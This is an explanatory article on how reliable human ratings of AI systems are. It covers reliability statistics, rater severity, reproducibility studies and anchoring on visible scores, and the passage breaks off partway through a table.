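# How reliable are human ratings of AI behaviour? The effects of visible scores, condition order, control groups and weak instruments

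## What a human rating of an AI system is, and what makes it reliable

A human rating of an AI system is a person's judgement of the system's behaviour or output, given as a number on a scale or as a choice between two outputs. The rater may be a user, an expert or a crowd worker (someone paid to do small tasks online). Companies use ratings to decide which version of a system to release, and developers train language models (programs that generate text) on them. Researchers use them to support claims that one system is more helpful, trustworthy or cooperative than another.

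A simple rating experiment needs two versions of an assistant and a group of people to rate them. Suppose version A answers customers' questions curtly and version B answers them in a friendly tone. Forty raters read the answers and score their helpfulness from 1 to 5. Version A averages 3.5 and version B 3.8. *Mind the Style* (2026) describes a similar real comparison, between a friendly and a direct version of a chatbot named NAVI.

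We can't tell from the average alone whether version B scored 0.3 points higher because it helps people more, because a few generous raters happened to score it, or because friendliness makes an equally useful answer look better.

### Scales, choices and questionnaires

The 1-to-5 score is a scale rating. It is quick to collect and easy to average, but people use scales differently, so one rater's 3 may be another's 4. Rater severity is a rater's stable tendency to score lower or higher than others on the same material. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) had crowd workers rate the creativity of drawings by 14 AI models from 1 to 5. Before averaging, it re-expressed every score relative to that rater's mean and spread, so that a harsh rater's 3 and a lenient rater's 4 could count the same.

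A pairwise choice avoids the problem by asking only which of two outputs is better. In *HAL* (2026), participants talked to two chatbots side by side, in random order, for at least two turns each. They then said which one seemed more human-like on a five-point scale from "Certainly A" through "Tie" to "Certainly B". Researchers usually turn many such choices into a win rate or a score like a chess rating. These choices don't measure how good each output is on its own, so the winner of a pair may still be bad.

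In a multi-item questionnaire, each rater responds to several statements, and researchers average the answers to those that measure the same thing. *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) presents one for chatbots, virtual characters and social robots. It covers 19 constructs, such as trust and believability, and raters mark their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale. The long version has 90 statements, about four for each construct or part of a construct, and the short version has 24, one for each. The team wanted a common questionnaire because researchers were using so many different ones. In their earlier survey of one conference's papers, 81 studies used 89 questionnaires, and 76% of those questionnaires appeared in only one paper each. Two studies that both report "trust" may therefore have used quite different questions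 to measure it.

### The true-score model

Classical test theory, the branch of statistics behind most questionnaires, starts by splitting every observed rating in two:

observed rating = true value + error

The true value is the score that would remain if chance had no effect. The error is whatever pushes a single rating away from it, such as a lapse of attention, a strict rater, or an odd reading of the question. *How many days are needed?*, a paper on activity trackers that uses the same model, lists the assumptions that errors average out to zero, do not depend on the true value, and do not predict one another.

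Even one person's ratings of the same exchange can vary widely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. A user typed "Hello", the chatbot replied with a polite greeting, and the same annotator scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper interprets these scores as reflecting no real preference, but notes that the annotator may have misunderstood the scale.

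Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the things rated. Statisticians measure variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which gives:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If the true values of a set of answers have a variance of 0.5, and raters' errors also have a variance of 0.5, the reliability of one rating is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so half of the variation in ratings is noise. Averaging the scores of four independent raters leaves the variance of the true values at 0.5, because the true value of each answer is the same in all four scores. The errors partly cancel, so their variance falls to a quarter of 0.5, or 0.125. Reliability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8.

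The same reasoning for any number of raters leads to the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. If r is the reliability of one rater, then:

reliability of the average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5 and k = 4, this again gives 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. The gains from adding raters shrink quickly, and it takes nine raters to reach 0.9 and nineteen to reach 0.95.

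Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender used the formula to decide how many raters to hire. In a pilot with 30 drawings, a single creativity rating had a reliability of 0.33, so one rater's score would have been a poor guide to any one drawing. With so few drawings, the true reliability could plausibly have been as low as 0.21, in which case they would need to average twelve ratings to reach their target of 0.75. They hired twelve raters per drawing, and the averages in the full study had a reliability of 0.80.

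The Spearman–Brown formula holds only if the extra raters resemble the first ones. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of rating children's aggressiveness. A researcher who has trained two students as judges can train more, but one who relies on a child's parents cannot find more raters like them. The same problem arises in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which uses language models as judges. Its five judges were deliberately chosen from different model families, so the paper treats the formula's result as an upper bound.

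Adding questions improves reliability less than adding raters does. Averaging one person's answers to four statements about trust evens out the quirks of each statement, but the average still reflects that person's severity and mood that day. *Mind the Style* adapted a conversation satisfaction inventory whose original validation reported reliabilities of about 0.90 to 0.97. Those figures compare one half of the questions with the other half, so they don't show whether a second rater would agree with the first.

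Reliability also depends on what people rate. If two assistants are nearly equal, the true variance is close to zero, and even careful raters will produce an unreliable comparison. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports an extreme case of low reliability in workers' ratings averaged by occupation. When it split the raters at random into halves, the two halves' averages correlated at only 0.049, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.093 for all the raters together. Ratings pooled into larger families of occupations reached 0.731. The occupation figure reflects both disagreement between raters and chance differences in which tasks each occupation received, so it does not show that people disagree this badly about the same response. It still matters for anyone who tests an automatic judge against these averages, because a measure with reliability r can correlate with an error-free score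 at no more than the square root of r. Here that limit is about 0.30, even for a perfect judge, if the measurement model's conditions hold.

### Error that averaging removes, and bias that it leaves

When ratings are averaged, errors that differ between raters tend to cancel out, but a bias that all raters share remains. If an assistant deserves a 3.0 and its confident tone raises every rater's score by 0.4, four raters will average somewhere near 3.4, and four thousand will average almost exactly 3.4.

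A bias that all raters share cancels out of a comparison if it raises the ratings of both versions equally, but it distorts the comparison if it affects only one. The reliability figure doesn't reveal this distortion, because the formula counts a bias shared by every rater as true variance, which makes the ratings look more reliable. Ratings therefore also need validity, which means that they measure what their users say they measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of weight.

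Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found such a bias in ratings of that year's language models. They had models write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, and varied the style with instructions that the raters did not see. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain reply, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic, and another asked for an authoritative, persuasive one. One group of crowd workers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third scored how assertive and how complex each text was. The guidelines for marking errors told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Since a change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves.

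The table gives the share of texts that the crowd workers marked as having a factual error, then the share that Hosking and colleagues marked as having one. It leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer.

| Wording | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the wording grew more confident, the authors found more errors and the crowd workers reported fewer. A developer who relied on the crowd would have picked the assertive version as the most accurate of the three, when it was the least accurate. The percentages are rough, because three hundred texts over five styles leave about sixty for each, and the authors say their annotations are not strictly unbiased. But the error rate the crowd reported fell by more than two thirds while the rate the authors found doubled, and the small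 sample is unlikely to explain changes that large.

The workers seem to have missed the same kinds of error rather than guessed at random. In an earlier round of the same study, they agreed fairly well with each other on factual errors, at 0.64 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings also depended on the questions. Raters who had to check for specific errors before giving an overall score tied that score more closely to the errors than raters who gave only the overall score.

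Later work has found that confident wording also sways people in languages other than English and in tasks other than rating. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants hard trivia questions with the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. In all five languages studied, they relied too much on confident openings. Even GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study, was wrong in about 15% of its strongly worded answers.

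A label, like tone, can affect how people rate an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants judged the accuracy of chatbot answers labelled as high or low confidence. Their ratings averaged 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence ones. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the label affected perceived accuracy about as much as actual accuracy did, and both effects were small.

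Length and layout are harder to judge, because longer answers may be better. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators relied on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual mistakes. *RSI Arena* (2026) collected 795 pairwise votes and found a correlation of 0.78 between a model's typical answer length and its rating. A statistical adjustment for style reduced the gap between the best and worst of its ten models from 365 points to 208. A large part of the gap was therefore associated with style, but the adjustment does not show whether voters rewarded padding or whether the stronger models' answers also contained more substance.

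Raters can also apply a looser rule than the researcher intended. A summary counts as faithful only if its source supports every sentence, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, argue that people often pass a summary when the source supports most of its sentences. They had five language models check summaries sentence by sentence, then looked at those that humans had approved but all five models had faulted. The share of approved summaries that all five models faulted ranged from 2% in one benchmark to 40% in another. An annotator reviewed 78 of the faulted sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The method finds only mistakes that language models can detect.

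Whether a tendency that raters share is a bias depends on what the rating is meant to measure. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowd workers consistently saw more empathy than trained experts did. The crowd's scores are too high if the rating is meant to measure skill in empathic communication, but crowd workers may be the better raters of how supported an ordinary person would feel.

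### Two designs and three statistics

In a within-subject design, each of the forty raters scores both versions of the assistant. Differences in severity largely cancel, because a harsh rater is harsh to both, but the version a rater sees first can affect their score for the second. In a between-subject design, twenty raters score version A and the other twenty score version B. No rater can compare the two versions, and differences in severity between the groups add noise. With random assignment, chance alone decides who gets which version, so on average harsh and generous raters are spread evenly across the groups.

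Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, which is the square root of their variance. If the helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1, the gap of 0.3 points is a d of 0.3. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender report a large difference, with a d of 0.88. On a creativity scale from 0 to 1, the AI drawings averaged 0.56 and a sample of human drawings averaged 0.41.

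A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if no real difference existed. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) judged whether a person or a machine had written pieces of news, and they gave human and machine texts almost the same scores (d = 0.04, p = 0.38). This p-value means that if the true difference were zero, chance would produce a gap at least this large in 38% of such studies, not that there is a 38% probability that the true difference is zero.

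A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the difference. Researchers compute a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true difference in 95% of repeated studies. For the creativity gap of 0.15, the interval ran from 0.13 to 0.17. A narrow interval like this one indicates little random error, but it does not rule out a bias that all the raters share. If a friendly tone only made version B look more helpful, a study with enough raters would still produce a tiny p-value and a narrow interval around the wrong number. Before crediting the 0.3 points to the assistant, researchers need to check which features of the experiment itself could have affected the ratings.

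## Testing reliability: the same rater again, another rater, the whole experiment again

The formula for reliability contains the true value of each answer, which nobody can observe, so researchers estimate reliability by repeating the measurement. They can ask the same rater to judge a system again, show the same material to another rater, or run the whole experiment again with new people. A rater who is always harsh looks reliable when researchers compare her only with herself, and they need a second rater to detect the harshness. Two raters who work from the same instructions may agree with each other and still produce a result that another laboratory can't reproduce.

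### Measuring agreement

For numerical ratings, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Researchers calculate it from a table with one row for each answer and one column for each rater. Its two common versions treat rater severity differently:

consistency ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + error variance)

agreement ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + error variance)

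Suppose one rater gives three answers the scores 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The raters differ only in severity, by one point on every answer. The consistency ICC does not include this difference, so it is 1. The agreement ICC does include it. The variance between the answers is 1 and the variance between the two raters' averages is 0.5, so the agreement ICC is 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

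Consistency is enough when every rater scores both versions of an assistant, because differences in how harshly they score then cancel out. Absolute agreement matters when different raters score different answers, or when a company compares the scores with a fixed pass mark. A reader who sees only "ICC = 0.8" can't tell whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, or whether it describes one rater or the more reliable average of several.

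Many judgements are labels instead of numbers, such as when a reviewer reads a transcript and marks whether the assistant did something unsafe. The obvious measure of reliability, the percentage of transcripts on which two reviewers agree, is misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 transcripts and each flags 5 as unsafe, but they never flag the same one. They agree on the 90 transcripts that neither flagged, so their agreement is 90%, even though they disagree about every transcript that either flagged.

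Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each reviewer had picked 5 of the 100 transcripts at random, both would flag a given transcript with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, so the reviewers agreed slightly less often than if they had picked at random. If each had flagged 50 transcripts and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.8.

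Kappa is also unstable when a behaviour is rare. The reviewers flagged five transcripts each, and every one they both flagged raises kappa by 0.21. Three shared flags give 0.58 and four give 0.79, so a single transcript can make the reviewers' agreement look mediocre or good. For rare behaviours, it also helps to know how many transcripts each reviewer flagged and how many they both flagged.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It copes with more than two raters and with missing ratings, and researchers can adapt it to numerical scales:

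alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. For the hundred transcripts, the observed disagreement is 10% and the expected disagreement is about 9.5%, so alpha is also about −0.05.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found this problem in real labels. The labels were for political texts rather than AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies. For each of 14 published studies, the three authors independently marked whether 100 texts contained a particular concept. On average, two of them agreed on 88% of the texts when marking fiscal policy and 90% when marking commercial issues. Yet alpha was 0.73 for fiscal policy and only 0.37 for commercial issues, which were marked as present in fewer than 14% of the labels. In all four studies with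 such rare concepts, raw agreement was above 85% and alpha was below 0.45.

### The same rater again

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, collected repeated ratings while studying which game-playing AI agents people like as partners. In the first of their three studies, 101 people played Coins, in which two players move around a small grid picking up coloured coins. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two. The researchers trained two agents to pursue only their own score and two to take both players' scores into account. In each pair, one agent played steadily, while a "trembling hand" replaced about half of the other's chosen moves.

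Each person played twelve one-minute games, three with each agent. After every game they rated the agent on a five-point scale for traits including "warm" and "competent". Across the three ratings of each agent, the ICC was 0.68 for "warm" (95% interval 0.64 to 0.71) and 0.57 for "competent" (0.52 to 0.61). If these figures describe single ratings, about a third of the variation in warmth scores and more than two fifths of the variation in competence scores was not consistent between games.

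McKee and colleagues call these ratings highly consistent, which seems too strong for a coefficient of 0.57. Averaged over 101 players, the ratings did separate the agents clearly. People rated the agents rewarded for both scores as much warmer, and the steady agents as more competent. But one player's rating after one game would have been an unreliable way to judge an agent.

The same paper contains much higher reliability figures, 0.93 for warmth and 0.92 for competence. They come from comparing a player's scores after a single game for two adjectives describing the same trait, such as "warm" and "well-intentioned". They therefore don't show how stable a player's opinion was from one game to the next.

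Even the repeated ratings don't isolate the rater's own inconsistency. Each agent kept its colour throughout the session, so a player could remember calling the yellow one warm and repeat the score, which would make the ICC too high. But each game was also new, with coins in different places and the trembling agents' moves going wrong at different moments, so a player who lowered a competence score may have been right to do so. To isolate the rater's inconsistency, researchers would have to show the same recording again, preferably once the rater has had time to forget the first score. The third study in the paper had no repeated ratings, because each player met one agent and rated it once.

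### Another rater

A second rater may differ from the first in severity and interpretation, and these differences matter more for some judgements than for others. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studies how the language model GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit posts by people who are upset or want advice. Its scoring scheme measures three kinds of behaviour: soothing the user, reframing the situation by offering another way to see it, and endorsing the user's own account of what happened and who was to blame.

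Two annotators from a university counselling programme independently scored the same 60 replies. The researchers compared their scores with weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as partial agreement. Kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement. Then 94 members of the public scored replies with a simplified version of the form, about three people to each reply. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single public rater was just under 0.3 for soothing and for reframing, and 0.08 for endorsement.

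By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging eight or nine such raters would give a reliability of 0.75 for soothing or reframing. Endorsement would take 35. Even the 35 is uncertain, because the 95% interval for endorsement runs from −0.01 to 0.19, and if the true figure is zero, no number of raters will be enough. The experts' figures are uncertain too. With only 60 replies, their kappa for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

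People agree least about whether a chatbot has endorsed the user's view, which may well be the judgement that matters most here. A chatbot that agrees with an angry user's version of a quarrel could make the quarrel worse, although the study did not measure this. Both experts marked endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority vote of the public raters missed 12 of them. A developer who relied on these votes would underestimate how often the chatbot took the user's side.

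Chi and colleagues asked annotators whether a behaviour occurred and, only if it did, how strongly, because weighted kappa is unstable when a behaviour is rare and most replies score zero. The hundred transcripts show that a yes-or-no question doesn't solve this problem by itself. Choosing replies with a wide range of endorsement helped more, because it gave the annotators enough cases to disagree about.

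Low agreement may also come from the instructions. Across the 14 political concepts that Nakamura and colleagues labelled, alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, although the same three people did all the labelling. For one of the harder concepts, whether a text discusses a foreign adversary's domestic politics, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include, and guidance for mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

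The three coders had seen those texts before, so familiarity could explain part of the improvement. But most of the recent language models that labelled the same texts also came closer to the human labels, and a model that starts afresh has no memory of the first round. Two of the smaller models did worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions. These results suggest that unclear rules had caused much of the original disagreement.

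Clear rules don't guarantee validity. As Nakamura and colleagues point out, a keyword count is easy to reproduce but may have little to do with the concept it is meant to measure. Raters may also agree because they can all see the same score while they work. A report of a high reliability coefficient should therefore describe what the raters saw and what they were told to judge.

### A new reviewer who hid an improvement

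Rater severity is especially damaging when the raters change over time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes a case at micro1, a company that recruits and vets professionals for remote work. Its AI agent, Zara, interviews tens of thousands of job candidates a week by video call. From late March to August 2026, reviewers watched recordings of some of these interviews and scored them with a checklist. The checklist had nine categories, including latency (how long Zara took to respond), conversation structure and audio quality. An interview's score in each category was the share of items it passed. The average of the nine scores, expressed in standard deviations, was the index of how well Zara was working.

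The reviewers scored 2,611 interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B started with that day's batch and scored about half of each batch from then on. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch.

Reviewer B was much stricter than reviewer A, scoring the batches they shared 0.79 standard deviations lower on average. In the raw averages, which do not adjust for this difference, Zara's index rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. That is indistinguishable from zero, and a manager could easily have read it as a null result.

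Zhang and Esposito describe each score with a simple model:

score = state of the agent + severity of the rater + noise

Averaging the scores in a batch removes most of the noise, but not the effect of how severe its reviewers are. Reviewer A scored the whole batch of 9 May. By 10 August, reviewer B, who scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than A, was scoring 112 of the 260 interviews, or 43%. This lowered the batch average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. Between those dates, the agent's score rose by 0.48 after adjusting for the reviewers, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 because reviewer B's lower scores offset most of the gain.

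The adjustment was possible because the two reviewers overlapped. Interviews in the same batch took place at about the same time, so both reviewers saw the agent in roughly the same state, and the gap between their averages gives the difference in severity. Reviewer A's scores from different batches then show how the agent changed, because A's severity is present in all of them. If A had left on the day B arrived, scores would have dropped at the changeover, and no calculation could have shown how much of the drop came from B's stricter standards and how much from a worse agent.

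After the adjustment, the index rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month (standard error 0.021), and Zhang and Esposito estimate a rise of 0.53 over the whole period. As a check, they also used only reviewer A's scores, which need no adjustment for severity, and found a similar trend of 0.124 a month. Reviewers also had a large effect on individual scores. The batch an interview belonged to explained 1.4% of the variation in the index, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

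The method assumes that neither reviewer receives systematically harder interviews and that each reviewer's severity stays the same over time. The second assumption is only roughly true. Reviewer B was stricter in all nine shared batches, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, which is more variation than chance would normally produce. The adjustment is therefore good enough for measuring a trend over several months but not for judging one batch. If both reviewers had slowly become more lenient, their scores would look the same as if the agent had improved.

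Severity also varied by category. Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and the two agreed about whether the video had frozen. They tended to agree on whether something had happened and to differ on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. Reviewer B was more lenient on the worst failures, flagging 2.0% of interviews while A flagged 5.0%. Adding a single correction to all of B's scores would have introduced new errors, so the researchers estimated severity separately for each category.

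The index itself was incomplete. After a large software update in April, it rose by 0.20 standard deviations while the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The update may have fixed small faults and introduced a serious one, although a fault in the recording system may have caused some of the failures. When micro1 was testing versions of the agent before release, reviewers' overall impression of them at one point fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the checklist scores barely moved. The reviewers had evidently noticed something the checklist didn't cover.

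Support tickets offer some independent evidence that Zara improved, because they come from candidates rather than the reviewers. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. But the mix of candidates was also changing. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April and 44% for jobs posted in August, and we can't tell from the data whether the newer candidates had smoother calls for reasons unrelated to Zara. The improvement is plausible, partly because the checklist categories that improved were mostly ones that micro1's engineers had worked on, but it is less certain than the gap between the reviewers.

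Esposito is also micro1's chief economist, according to *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026), the company's announcement of an online event. micro1 benefits from evidence that its agent improved, and from the paper's argument that an evaluation programme costing about $7,800 a month in reviewers' pay could plausibly cover its cost, which is a reason for caution about both claims. The connection casts less doubt on the reviewer gap, which appeared in every shared batch and reflects badly on the company's raw scores.

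Even carefully adjusted ratings go out of date. The index moved between batches when micro1 had recorded no change to the agent, perhaps because a supplier had updated a model without announcing it or because different people were applying. Zhang and Esposito estimate that if micro1 had stopped evaluating, after about five weeks it could no longer have told whether a change as large as April's had occurred. That estimate rests on only 14 batches, and anything from 1 to 21 weeks would fit the data.

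They advise keeping at least one reviewer on every batch and giving some of each batch to two reviewers. A and B had divided the batches between them, so the data show how far their averages differ but not how closely they would agree about the same interview. If both had scored a few dozen of the same recordings, the company could also have calculated an ICC.

### The whole experiment again

Two raters in the same study usually share a recruitment website, a questionnaire and a set of instructions. Repeating the whole experiment tests whether the result depends on these. Since 2021, a group of researchers has organised such repeats in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. They use shared tasks, in which several teams work on the same kind of problem and compare their results. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues describe the first one in *The ReproGen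 Shared Task on Reproducibility of Human Evaluations in NLG* (natural language generation, the branch of NLP concerned with producing text). They set it up because research on reproducibility had paid far less attention to human ratings than to automatic scores.

Five teams completed repeats for the second round of ReproGen, and the original results held up to varying degrees (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2022, *The 2022 Reprogen Shared Task On Reproducibility Of Evaluations In NLG*). The series later became ReproNLP, and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports on its fifth round. A related project, ReproHum, coordinates repeats of published human evaluations across partner laboratories.

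For a single score, such as a system's average rating, the organisers use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the original and repeated scores divided by their mean, corrected for the small number of scores. For a whole set of scores, they use the correlation between the original and the repeat. They also count how many of the original conclusions the repeat supports.

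These measures can give different impressions of the same repeat. Suppose one laboratory finds that version A of an assistant averages 3.5 for helpfulness and version B averages 3.8, while a second laboratory gets 3.7 for A and 3.6 for B. The scale starts at 1, so we first subtract 1 from every score to keep the starting point from affecting the result. Version A's scores become 2.5 and 2.7. Their mean is 2.6 and their standard deviation is 0.14, so the coefficient of variation is about 5% before the correction. Version B's is about the same. Both scores look quite reproducible, but the laboratories disagree about which version is more helpful and would release different ones.

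*A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output* (Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues, 2022) was one of the repeats in the 2022 round. The team chose a 2019 experiment by Sashank Santhanam and Samira Shaikh on which way of collecting ratings is most reliable. Participants read short conversations, each with four possible replies, three from language models and one from a person, and judged how readable and coherent each reply was.

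In the original experiment, one group of forty participants rated the replies on a six-point scale. A second group of forty gave each reply a number relative to a reference value of 100, and a third group of forty did the same with reference values from an automatic measure. A fourth group of forty ranked the four replies from best to worst. For the repeat, Braggaar and colleagues recruited 40 to 42 people for each method. The table compares the consistency ICCs from the two experiments.

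| Method | Readability, 2019 | Readability, repeat | Coherence, 2019 | Coherence, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Number relative to 100 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Number relative to an automatic score | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

In 2019 the six-point scale looked like a poor choice, especially for absolute agreement, where its ICC for readability was only 0.59. In the repeat that figure was 0.87 and the scale was at or near the top on every measure, so the repeat gave no reason to abandon simple scales. The average ratings of individual replies were more consistent between the two experiments for coherence (correlations of 0.61 to 0.82) than for readability (0.39 to 0.64).

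Braggaar and colleagues list eight findings from the original and count five as replicated. Three of the five are that raters are more reliable if they finish quickly, if they have never evaluated a chatbot's output before, and if they have never used a chatbot. Much of the apparent support for these three may come from differences in group size. The 42 people who used the six-point scale had an ICC of 0.90 for readability. If that is the reliability of their average rating, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.66 for the average of any nine of them and 0.88 for any 33. The nine slower participants had an ICC of 0.68 and the 33 faster ones had 0.88, so group size alone accounts for the difference.

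The comparison by experience with evaluation has the same problem with group size. The ten experienced raters had an ICC of 0.74, where the formula predicts 0.68, and the 32 inexperienced raters had 0.88, where it predicts 0.87. Individually, the experienced raters seem to have been slightly more consistent. Group size doesn't explain everything, since the slower people who rated readability relative to 100 did worse than the formula predicts. But advice to prefer inexperienced raters would be poorly supported, even though the finding officially replicated.

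One of the failures to replicate is equally hard to interpret. In the original, ratings of readability and coherence were strongly correlated under both methods that used reference values (0.79 and 0.77). In the repeat, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.24. Perhaps the new participants separated the two qualities better, or the difference may come from the calculation. The original researchers had transformed the raw numbers for exactly these two methods, and Braggaar and colleagues could not work out how, despite several attempts to contact them.

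Other parts of the experiment were hard to copy too. The original surveys were available only as PDF files, and the team spent about four hours retyping each one. The survey website could not reproduce the original ranking task exactly. The new participants took an average of 58 minutes to complete the six-point survey, compared with 33 in the original, and nobody knows why. A repeat with so many small differences tests whether a finding is robust, but if the finding doesn't recur, the repeat can't show which difference was responsible.

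Missing information of this kind is a common obstacle. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers on how NLP researchers evaluate their systems and found that incomplete documentation and inaccessible code or data hinder attempts to repeat studies, especially human evaluations. Only about 9% of the papers dealt with reporting. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examines how recent papers report their human evaluations, and notes that researchers increasingly use human ratings to check whether language models can act as judges. Flaws in the ratings then carry over to any automatic judge that passes the check.

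When two runs of the same experiment disagree, the cause may be chance differences in the raters or material, or poor experimental practice. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, argue that researchers should pool comparable studies in systematic reviews, so that no conclusion rests on a single run. They also note that the field has almost no such reviews.

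Agreement between two runs doesn't prove the result is right either, because a faithful repeat copies the original's mistakes. Dhar and colleagues mention software bugs that persisted even though the results reproduced. Repeating a rating experiment can also preserve flaws in its design. If the original questionnaire showed raters a number that influenced their scores, an exact repeat will show it to the new raters too.

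## When raters can see a score while they rate

Suppose that the forty raters who judge the helpfulness of versions A and B see a line such as "Automatic quality score: 4.2 out of 5" above each answer. Many rating experiments show such a number or label. It may be a reference score for comparison, a verdict suggested by another AI system, or a count of other people's votes. Raters often shift their ratings towards what they see. Whether this makes the ratings worse depends on why they shift them and how good the visible score is.

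### Anchoring, or sensible use of information

Anchoring is the pull of a rating towards a number seen beforehand. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. The pull occurs even when the number is uninformative, according to the summary of their work in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a study of whether language models that act as judges have a similar weakness. A simple formula describes the pull:

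rating = (1 − w) × own impression + w × visible score

Here w is the weight the rater gives to the visible score. If her own impression of an answer is 3, the visible score is 5, and w is 0.25, she rates the answer 3.5.

A weight above zero doesn't prove that the rater has made a mistake, because she may be treating the score as the opinion of someone else who has looked at the same answer. Suppose her impressions and the visible scores each have an error variance of 0.5, and their errors are independent. Averaging the two reduces the error variance to 0.25, so she would be less accurate if she ignored the score. But if the visible scores were random, averaging would pull her rating halfway towards a meaningless number.

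Researchers can separate the two cases only if they control the score. They can show some raters a score that they know is wrong, or that they picked at random, and compare them with raters who saw no score. Even then, a rater who follows a false score may be behaving reasonably, since she couldn't know it was false. Her reasons matter less to a company that uses the ratings. If she copies an accurate AI score, however sensibly, she adds no information, and a company that treats her rating as a second opinion is counting the AI's opinion twice.

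### A reference reply worth 100 points

In the 2019 chatbot experiment that Braggaar and colleagues repeated, some participants rated replies relative to a reference value of 100. Earlier research had found that such references make raters more consistent. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked whether anchoring might cause this consistency.

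Seventy-seven workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read 50 sets of replies that three language models had written to short Reddit conversations. They gave each reply one number for readability (whether it was fluent and easy to understand) and another for coherence (whether it fitted the conversation). They could choose any numbers they liked.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to four groups in a two-by-two between-subject design. Two groups, 41 workers in all, also saw a reference reply from the original conversation, with its readability and coherence both given as 100. The other two groups, 36 workers in all, saw neither the reply nor its scores. In each pair, one group answered both questions on one screen and the other answered them on successive screens. The paper calls this second factor "presentation order", but it changed only the screen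 layout and not the sequence of the questions, so the experiment can't show an order effect.

When both questions were on one screen, the average rating was 58.92 without the reference and 72.94 with it. When the questions were on successive screens, the averages were 61.25 and 69.02. The table gives each group's intraclass correlations (ICCs).

| Question | Layout | No reference | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
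| Readability | One screen | 0.74 | 0.921 |
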